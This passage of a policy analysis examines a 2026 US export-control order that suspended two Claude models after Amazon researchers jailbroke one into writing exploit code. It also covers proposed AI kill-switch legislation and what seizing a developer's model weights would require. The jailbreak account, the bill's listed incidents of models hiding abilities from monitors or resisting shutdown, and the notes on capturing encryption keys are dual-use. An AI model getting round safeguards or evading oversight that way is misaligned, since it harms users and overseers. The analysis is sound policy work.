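| Custody | Low: neither law allows the government to take a model | Partial: Anthropic could not reach the copies, but they ran on partners' platforms |

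The Pentagon got its copies of Anthropic's models through ordinary contracts, without using an emergency power or having any role in guarding the company. This gives some support to the argument that governments would gain control anyway, because a government that buys a model to run on closed systems may gain much of the control that critics fear a security partnership would give it. But a customer receives only the versions a developer agrees to deliver. Officials who guarded Anthropic's data centres and controlled access to them could also reach models it had not released or had refused to sell.

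## The order that took two Claude models offline, June 2026

The Pentagon spent the spring of 2026 trying to push Anthropic out of defence work, but the company kept releasing models. In June the Commerce Department used export-control law to take two of them off the market with a single letter. That law requires companies to get a licence before giving certain technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

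### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who use it to defend computer systems.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, had signed it. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad, with no exception for its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day but kept its older models running.

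Anthropic then spent two weeks working on the problem with officials and Amazon, whose researchers had found it. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the letter exempted, for Mythos 5 only, certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June Lutnick announced that the controls on both models "are withdrawn", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July and restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.

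### The security concern

Amazon's researchers had found a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that ended with Lutnick's letter.

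The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened in those hours. The White House called the order "a last resort" after a warning from "a highly credible trusted partner". CEPA, a think tank, points out that this partner, Amazon, both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, and never genuinely asked it to cooperate. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had assessed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, later said the company refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

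Anthropic also disputed the danger, though it had an obvious interest in doing so. On the day of the order, it said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities and that some, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability. On 30 June it added that every model it had tested could write the same exploit code. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the changes Anthropic made in June.

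The government's caution was easier to defend on 12 June than at the end of the month. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using the same abilities. An official who heard that someone had bypassed those safeguards could not know what else the technique could unlock. But that uncertainty better justifies a short pause for testing than 18 days of controls.

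Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk of spreading the model, but it has not published one.

### How the order worked

The order depended on four legal steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses.
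2. The department's regulations let it tell one company, privately and in writing, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter.
3. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.
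4. The letter treated letting someone use the models over the internet as a release of the models themselves.

The first three steps are routine. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department regularly uses "is informed" letters to stop American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and officials can send one without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. Kessler said they also did not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

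Formally, Anthropic could still have applied for licences. But it had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and the letter did not explain the security concern in enough detail for the company to know what would satisfy the department.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order covered only foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking their location would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Many people also use models indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company's internal tools and automated agents may send requests to a model on behalf of foreign employees, perhaps without anyone having deliberately chosen that model.

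The shutdown inside the United States was therefore a side effect of Anthropic's systems. A developer that had verified its customers' nationality in advance might have kept serving Americans. Verification would be expensive and would put off some customers, but it would weaken the government's power to stop a domestic release with an export rule.

It would not solve the problem of foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born. The rule would not affect those who have become citizens or permanent residents, but a developer that lost the rest could struggle to maintain the model or build the next one.

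### Was the order lawful?

The fourth step is the weak one. Someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to a technology is not a release. It also concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that using software remotely is not an export.

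Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it. The bill is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions, because legislators sometimes write a power into law just to settle whether it exists.

The government's best reply is that access to a model can leak its technology through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic could hardly deny this, because it has accused Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities this way. But under the regulations, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from the program to its source code. If that risk does not make releasing a program an export, it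 is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

The two provisions that the letter cited also fit the order poorly. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asking whether the department had gone through the interagency and public-notice process attached to that provision. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them. The other provision deals with military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order required a licence for every foreign national, including Canadians.

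The Commerce Department would have a much stronger case for an order against sending model weights abroad than for the June order, because anyone who receives the weights has the working model. Harvard Law Review accepts that giving someone the weights is probably a release. Such an order would also undermine one of Bostrom's protections for investors, which depends on keeping copies of the weights in other countries.

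### The limits on court review

Even a developer with good arguments would have trouble getting a judge to consider them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge federal agency decisions as arbitrary or poorly explained. Anthropic won a claim of that kind against the Pentagon in August. To challenge an export-control letter, it would mainly have to argue that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Judges also tend to defer to the government on exports. Cremean (2025), a law-journal article on the act, concludes that courts will uphold the agencies' decisions.

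Anthropic complied and negotiated. The first lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) says Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under both the export-control act and IEEPA, the emergency law behind Trump's tariffs. Legion also argued that the models were "informational materials", which IEEPA exempts.

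Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), an arms exporter challenged the State Department's policy of refusing it export licences. The department dropped the policy while the appeal was pending, so the court dismissed the case as moot and set aside the lower court's judgment. Courts sometimes make an exception for short-lived actions that are likely to happen again, but Legion would have to show that it expected another such order to affect it.

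This lets the government use a legally doubtful power repeatedly without a court ruling against it. It can send a letter, get what it wants in negotiations and withdraw the letter before a judge decides whether the order was lawful.

Anthropic took the models offline within hours of the order, whereas in March it had waited 27 days for a court to block the Pentagon's measures. The June controls lasted only 18 days, so they might have ended before a court acted even if Anthropic had sued at once. If a model's useful life is three months, as jhallard estimates, 18 days offline takes up roughly a fifth of it, which gives a developer good reason to settle.

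### What Anthropic changed and promised

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. In more than 99 per cent of cases, it stops the technique that Amazon reported, and Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to an older model. It also interrupts more harmless coding work than before. Anthropic had maintained that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, so it made its product worse for some customers to fix a fault it considered minor.

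The company also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and assign its own technical staff to help test them.
- It will tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide a significant amount of computing power for it.
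- It will work on a shared voluntary security standard for the industry.

Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that he had lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, DW reported. He also wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

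It is hard to say how much of this the order achieved. Anthropic had been testing models with government partners for nearly two years, and said its commitments combined that work with new proposals. The classifier is the clearest result, because Anthropic built it to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The order may also have contributed to the offers of early access and computing power, but Anthropic might have made them anyway under the executive order Trump signed on 2 June. That executive order set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government a new model up to 30 days before release.

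The commitments do not give officials the weights. They can test a new model with Anthropic's help, but the company still holds it.

| Kind of control | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | High | Both models went offline worldwide within hours, though the order did not prevent training |
| Service | Low | The government gained early access for testing, not a right to use the models for its own work |
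| Terms | Low | Anthropic's limits on military use did not change |
| Direction | Partial | Anthropic retrained a safeguard, but still chose what to build next |
| Custody | Low | The weights, the keys and the machines stayed where they were |

The high score for stopping is good evidence for one part of the "anyway" argument. A government that can take models offline with a letter gains little extra power to halt releases by guarding a developer's data centres. But the order did not bring the government any closer to running Mythos 5 without Anthropic's help.

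### Pressure on other developers

Other developers had to take the threat seriously once they saw the order work. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, one of them announced that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Mayer Brown reports that the developer said officials had asked for this. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

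The executive order of 2 June had made early review voluntary. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'", because a developer that declines must now consider the threat of immediate export controls. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

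The threat may also discourage criticism. The Next Web (2026) relayed a Politico report in which an adviser to several frontier developers said the companies felt "like they're walking on eggshells" because they feared that lobbying too hard for clear rules could bring export controls or other retaliation. An unnamed executive called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". These are anonymous complaints from people with an interest in the outcome, but Kessler's answer gives them some support.

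Michael made the threat more explicit in October. By then he was also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force, and handled its relations with developers. In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael cited past limits on exporting encryption and said the government had many other tools, including the Justice Department.

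His vow did not change the law, and the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issues export-control letters. The vow might even help a developer in court. Export controls are meant to keep technology from dangerous foreign users, so a developer that received a letter after a quarrel with officials could quote Michael as evidence that they were punishing it for being uncooperative. If the quarrel was about its public statements, it could also bring a First Amendment claim. The limits on reviewing export decisions would not rule out that claim. Judge Lin had similarly used officials' own words against them in August.

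Using the power often would also drive foreign customers away. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a model that anyone can download and run, and advertised it as free of borders. A Japanese developer promoted its own system as carrying no risk of export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that countries without a frontier developer can lose access to American models "in days, without notice". They advise such countries to negotiate guarantees and keep downloadable models in reserve, and a future American order would not reach customers that follow this advice.

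### Proposals for a power to stop AI systems

The June order led to calls for a law written specifically for frontier AI. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power to treat frontier AI as a security asset but no coherent rules for using that power. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of frontier models and have emergency powers proportionate to the risk. He answers the objection that companies would capture such an agency by saying that in June one company's untested claim about a competitor's product had already determined what the public could use.

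In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But it argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases.

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced a bill to create a narrower power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their models. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to use that ability. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them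 in the previous year.

The bill defines serious incidents as:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage
- a model concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from the systems that monitor it
- a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Incidents during structured testing do not count. The Fable 5 jailbreak probably would not have qualified, because researchers found it and nobody reported any resulting harm.

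A developer would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The developer could challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. This process would be nearly as fast as the June letter, but officials would have to identify an incident, respond in proportion to it and report to Congress.

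The bill would require a developer to preserve the model's weights after an order, but not to hand them over. Officials could inspect the developer's sites to check that it had obeyed. The bill would not change the Export Control Reform Act, so the Commerce Department could still send letters like the one in June when the bill's conditions were not met.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, the kill switch bill was in committee in late August. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first.

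Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader power in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He had already supported mandatory testing before release, with a government power to block unsafe models. His November outline would also let the government block risky training. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

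| Measure | Status | What it lets the government stop |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Law since 2018 | Exports of controlled technology, and remote use of a model if the Commerce Department's disputed reading is right |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | A presidential order, voluntary for developers | Nothing directly |
| Michael's October vow | A statement of intent | Nothing beyond existing law |
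| AI Kill Switch Act | A bill, not law | A model in use, after a serious incident |
| Amodei's November outline | A proposal, not law | Risky training |

A power over training would go further than anything the government did in June, when Anthropic could have kept developing Mythos 5 with its American staff. Officials would also have to judge a model before it exists, which is harder than testing a finished one.

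According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Michael had made a similar complaint about developers that ask the government to stop them so that their rivals do not reach the same goal first. A leading company may gain from rules that smaller competitors struggle to afford. But Anthropic would have to obey the rules too, and it had already learned in June how officials might stop a model without such rules.

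## What it would take to seize an AI developer

The June 2026 order took two Claude models offline within hours but left their weights with Anthropic. To run a model itself, a government would need the weights, the keys to decrypt them, suitable computers and people who understand the system. A security partnership could give it some of these before any emergency.

Two hypothetical American developers in the late 2020s have equally capable models. The independent developer guards its own weights in data centres it rents from a cloud company. The partnered developer keeps its weights at a site that the government owns, guards and accredits, where cleared government staff help run the machines and manage the keys.

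Nobody has yet built a site like the partnered developer's. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo judged that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. Building full-scale facilities that could do both would cost tens of billions of dollars. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

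### From the order to the next model

The table lists who would have to cooperate at each step and how long that step might take. The times are rough estimates that assume the developer objects.

| Step | Independent developer | Partnered developer | Who could go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The president and his lawyers: a day without a statute, months with a compulsory military order first | The official in charge of the site: hours | The developer, once it knows |
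| Entry | The cloud company, or else police or soldiers: hours to a day | Government guards: no delay | The developer and the cloud company |
| Weights | Engineers who know which files matter: hours with their help, days or weeks without | Government operators: about an hour | The developer |
| Keys | At least two of the developer's key-holders: minutes if they agree, weeks or never if they refuse | Government key-holders: minutes | The developer and its key-holders |
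| Computers and power | The cloud company and its electricity supplier, or a government data centre: hours to days | Government operators: no delay | The developer and the cloud company |
| Staff to run the model | The developer's engineers: days or weeks to replace | Cleared staff on site: little delay | Employees, if officials tried to make them stay |
| Next model | Researchers and many more computers: many months | Much the same | The developer |

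A president could order the seizure of the independent developer in a day if, like Truman, he cited no statute. A compulsory military order would give him a better legal case, but he would have to wait through 60 days of congressional session if the order were large. The developer's lawyers could go to a judge as soon as they learned of the order. At the partnered site, the president might not need a seizure order, because an official could tell the site's manager to give another agency access. The developer could sue for breach of the partnership agreement, but only after it learned of the access.

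Officials would also need to know where the independent developer kept its model weights. According to *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, developers were moving weights into data centres, but some copies were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The cloud company would probably let officials in to protect its government contracts. It might still sue, especially if they took machines that served other customers.

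The keys would be the hardest thing to seize. Under the draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues, sensitive operations on the weights or keys need two authorised people, and the AI chips store keys in a component that the rest of the computer cannot read. RAND adds that a developer at its highest security level should have no back-up way to recover a lost key. If the key-holders refused to help, officials could occupy the building and still be unable to read the drives. A judge could jail the key-holders for defying an order to cooperate, but that would take time and would not help if they had already destroyed the keys.

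Encryption gives less protection against someone who controls the building. RAND warns that an intruder can install a device that records the keys when an authorised person next logs in, or freeze a computer's memory chips and read the keys left in them. If the model was running when officials arrived, they might also be able to prompt it without extracting the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that resist physical attack, but found that the makers of current commercial chips do not design against it.

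### Copying and running the model

Officials who could read the weights would have little trouble copying them. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, the arithmetic is:

2.8 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 2.8 terabytes = 22.4 trillion bits

22.4 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 2,240 seconds, or about 37 minutes

This assumes a 10-gigabit-per-second link, which is ordinary in a data centre. A model ten times as large would take just over six hours.

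The example matches a real model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a Chinese system with 2.8 trillion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot shrinks the files by storing most of the weights in half a byte each. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured the files at 1,560.94 gigabytes, which would take about 21 minutes to transfer over the same link.

Developers can slow down a thief by limiting how fast data can leave the sealed area that holds the weights. At one megabit per second, a 2.8-terabyte copy of the weights would take about 259 days to transfer. But the limit wouldn't stop officials in charge of the site, who could remove it or carry the weights out on a drive. The draft standard already allows large transfers on encrypted drives.

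Running the copy takes little hardware. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running AI models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Kimi K3 barely fits on a single server with eight of those chips, and it needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200 chips. Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100 chips, which are older still, for $64 an hour, and it was answering requests 11 minutes after the software started. A version stored at one byte per parameter would need nearly twice the memory, so perhaps two B300 servers.

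That is enough for a small team. A government would need many more machines to serve thousands of officials, and training a successor is a much bigger job. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4, which was done on many chips at once, would have taken a single chip thousands of years.

The software could cause more delay than the hardware. vLLM's engineers began preparing for Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, and they wrote special code for its unusual memory system. The model also needs its own program to turn a user's request into the form it expects. A government that seized a secret model would need the developer's versions of this software, and probably someone to explain them. The operators at the partnered site would already be using them.

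### Why a court cannot undo a copy

When the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, he returned the steel mills he had held for 55 days, which ended his control of them. A developer whose model the government had copied would still have the original, so instead of asking for its return, it would ask a judge to order officials to delete their copies and stop using them.

Officials might obey an order to delete the model, but nobody outside the government could be sure. A judge could demand sworn statements, appoint an inspector and punish anyone who lied. But the inspector could search only the places he knew about, and nothing would reveal a spare copy on a drive in a safe. Deletion also would not undo anything officials had already done with the model, such as finding weaknesses in other countries' computers or training another model on its answers.

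A court could try to stop the government from copying the weights, but it would have to act very quickly, because the copying could finish before a judge had started reading the case. In 1952, it took three weeks for a judge to order the return of the steel mills the government had seized.

A ruling would still be worth having because it could stop a law-abiding government from using the model openly, and a system with thousands of users is hard to hide. It would do less against a small group using the model in secret. The developer's best protection then might be that the group's copy would soon be out of date. Compensation could repay the shareholders, but it would not make anyone give up the model.

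### Which kinds of help transfer custody

RAND's five security levels build on one another. The lowest stops amateurs, and the third is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A company can meet most of the requirements up to that level itself. The fifth adds more guards, supervised access for everyone, a completely isolated network and the same protection as Top Secret intelligence. RAND's experts disagreed about how much security was necessary. Some thought the third level would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

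Much of the help a government could offer would leave developers in control of their models. Nevo wants intelligence agencies to warn companies about foreign plots, and NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop in July 2026 on securing AI data centres. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes regular interviews with developers' employees, emergency hotlines, drills, and inspectors who work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants. These inspectors would learn a great deal about a model but could not run it without the developer's permission.

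Outside testing also leaves the weights with the developer, though it can show the testers how to reach them. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems. They would use previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' logins. The developer would fix the weaknesses the agencies reported, but would have to trust them to report everything they found.

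Four other kinds of help would transfer custody, or part of it:

- *Guards* decide who enters the building. They can let officials in and keep the developer's staff out, but they cannot read encrypted weights.
- *Hosting* gives the government the machines. It can cut their power, watch how people use them and connect new equipment.
- *Keys* make the weights readable. A government that holds them needs only one copy of the files.
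- *Cleared staff* can run the model without the developer. If the government also issues the clearances, it can remove the developer's people by withdrawing them.

Nevo's full-scale sites would combine most of these. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories. The Defense Department would help with physical security, and only vetted people could enter. Smaller pilot sites could run models but not train large ones from scratch. They would also take in models found to be dangerous only after training. A developer might therefore agree to hand over its weights during a scare, with little time to negotiate conditions.

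Harris and Harris (2025), who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, give a reason to settle those conditions early. They argue in *America's Superintelligence Project* that developers cannot add this kind of security at the last minute, because secure buildings take years to plan and build. A developer that has not started by the time it needs a secure building may have to move into whatever the government has built.

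The developer could accept the building and guards but keep the keys that decrypt the weights. It could also split the keys so that decryption required one employee and one official. The two-person rule in the draft standard makes this technically easy. It resembles a requirement in the 1960s that two agencies agree on a code word before a nuclear weapon could be released. Splitting the keys would stop either side from acting alone, but only if the government had no other way to get them.

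Stronger private security can also make a seizure harder. Measures that keep out a Chinese intelligence officer, such as keys nobody can recover, also keep out an American one. However, some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. That would leave fewer people for a spy to recruit, but it could also make a seizure easier, because a president would have fewer people to win over.

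### The people who would leave

A seizure would initially give the government only the model that existed that day. jhallard argues that the government would struggle to get a good successor because developing one depends so much on the staff.

In this account, no one has a reliable recipe for a frontier model. Researchers guess at settings, rely on trends that may not continue, and sometimes get excellent results they can't explain. Much of what they know is not written down. The best researchers are often wealthy enough to ignore a pay rise, and California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements, so they can move to a rival at once.

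jhallard expects the damage to start quietly. People stop working late and write careful memos to protect themselves, and the version of the model that the government demanded takes twice as long as it should. Then three or four important people leave within a month, probably beginning with those who work on alignment, which means making models behave as intended. Their teams have to reorganise. Investors become nervous, so the company struggles to pay for the computers it has promised to buy. The government rescues it in return for board seats and more classified work, and the new clearance rules divide the staff. Customers drift away, taking with them the usage data that helps to improve the next model.

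The claim about staff is plausible. Meta hired leading researchers from its competitors for tens of millions of dollars each, but jhallard notes that Meta had not rejoined the leading developers by early 2026. Knowledge is also hard to collect by force if it is spread across many people. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* recommends dividing knowledge further, so that each employee knows only what the job requires. That protects a developer from spies, but it would leave officials unable to find anyone who could explain the whole system.

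Events have given less support to jhallard's claim about investors. In 2026 the government blacklisted Anthropic and forced two of its models offline, but investors bought its shares when it went public that November. A seizure would frighten investors much more, so this does not refute the claim, but it suggests that they can tolerate considerable government pressure on a company whose products are selling well.

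A government might also avoid the staff problem by giving what it seized to a cooperative competitor. jhallard thinks a rival could put a seized data centre to work within weeks. The developer's research methods would be harder to use, because they may suit only one kind of model, and the rival would not get the knowledge that only the developer's staff have. But it would still have a better chance than a team of officials starting from nothing.

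### When AI does more of the research

jhallard concedes that the staff may not keep this power. If AI takes over most of the work, a developer that once depended on 200 researchers might depend on 15 executives, whom a government can pressure much more easily. The government could then get what it wants by waiting. But jhallard also thinks the last 50 people in the building might prove impossible to replace.

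The share of AI developers' code written by AI has risen quickly. Employees of leading developers told Harris and Harris in February 2025 that AI had written up to half of their company's code. By October 2026 it wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Yet about 88 per cent of code changes there still needed a person to steer or contribute, so a government that lost the staff would lose people needed for most changes to the code.

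Choosing what to study is harder to automate than writing code, but there has been progress there too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended research tasks. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. The tasks were much smaller than building a frontier model, but a government that seized a system like Claude could plausibly use it to replace some of the people who left.

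Automation may also put more of a developer's knowledge in writing, because an AI system that runs experiments needs written instructions and leaves records of what it tried. Officials could seize those files along with the weights. They would still need enough computers for research, and the model might refuse to help them.

This makes the model's location more important. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a developer close to fully automating its research. At that point, the protected site would hold both the model and most of the workforce that builds the next one, so a government that controlled the site would have custody of both.

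### Putting numbers on added control

The following probabilities are invented to show how the subtraction works. They are for a government that sets out to take control within three months and is willing to break the law but not to use violence. It must complete four steps to get custody. The probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so the chance of getting custody is the four probabilities multiplied together.

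| Arrangement | Order takes effect before a court stops it | Entry | Finding the weights | Getting the keys | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No partnership | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Advice only, which leads to stronger private security | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Government site, but the company keeps the keys | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Government site and government keys | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

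On these numbers, advice reduces the government's chance of custody by 0.18. A government site adds only 0.07 if the company keeps the keys, but 0.60 if the government holds them. The keys matter so much because handing them over is the step that a few employees can most easily refuse. Someone who thinks employees would nearly always give in could raise the probability that they do from 0.50 to 0.90. The chance of custody without a partnership would then be 0.54, and the partnership would add 0.36.

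The next table compares no partnership with a government site and government keys for all five kinds of control.

| Kind of control | With partnership | Without | Added control | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | One letter took two models offline in June |
| Service | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.22 | Officials can already demand priority, but a developer can delay |
| Terms | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Whoever runs the copy can ignore the contract, though not the model's trained refusals |
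| Direction | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | The next model still depends on the staff |
| Custody | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | The government already has the building and the keys |

The argument that governments would gain control anyway works well for stopping but fails for custody. The average increase of 0.27 would hide this difference. Terms come close behind custody because a developer has trouble enforcing a contract on machines it cannot monitor. Anthropic was already in that position with its models on classified networks.

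Automation would change the figure for direction most. If a government with custody had an 80 per cent chance of building the next model without most of the staff, the government's overall chance of controlling direction would be 0.72 with the partnership (0.90 × 0.80) and 0.24 without it (0.30 × 0.80). The partnership would then add 0.48 to that chance, up from 0.10.

### If the government uses force

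The most serious objection to all these figures is that they leave out violence. A state with an army does not need guards already on site, because it can send soldiers to take the building the same day. RAND cites Myanmar, where on the day of the 2021 military coup armed soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND thinks such an operation would not be difficult for a state. No private security company could hold off an army, and a frightened employee might give up a key that no judge could have made them hand over.

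If the government used force, the four probabilities for the independent developer might rise to 1.00, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, which gives a 0.84 chance of custody. The same government would have a 0.95 chance of custody at the partnered site, so the partnership would add only 0.11. The argument that the government would gain control anyway is therefore largely right for a government willing to use force.

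But the reply works only if soldiers obey an order that many of them would recognise as illegal, reach the right buildings before anyone destroys the keys, and find the people who hold the keys. The president must also accept that by evening the whole country will know what he has done. That matters less to a general in the middle of a coup than to a president who needs Congress and the courts to keep working with him.

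A developer also doesn't know which kind of government it will face. If one in ten governments that wanted custody would use soldiers, the average added control would be 0.55, only slightly below the 0.60 for a government that would not. The partnership matters most for the other nine, whose officials would not threaten an engineer with a gun, though some might sign a form letting another agency into a building the government already owned.
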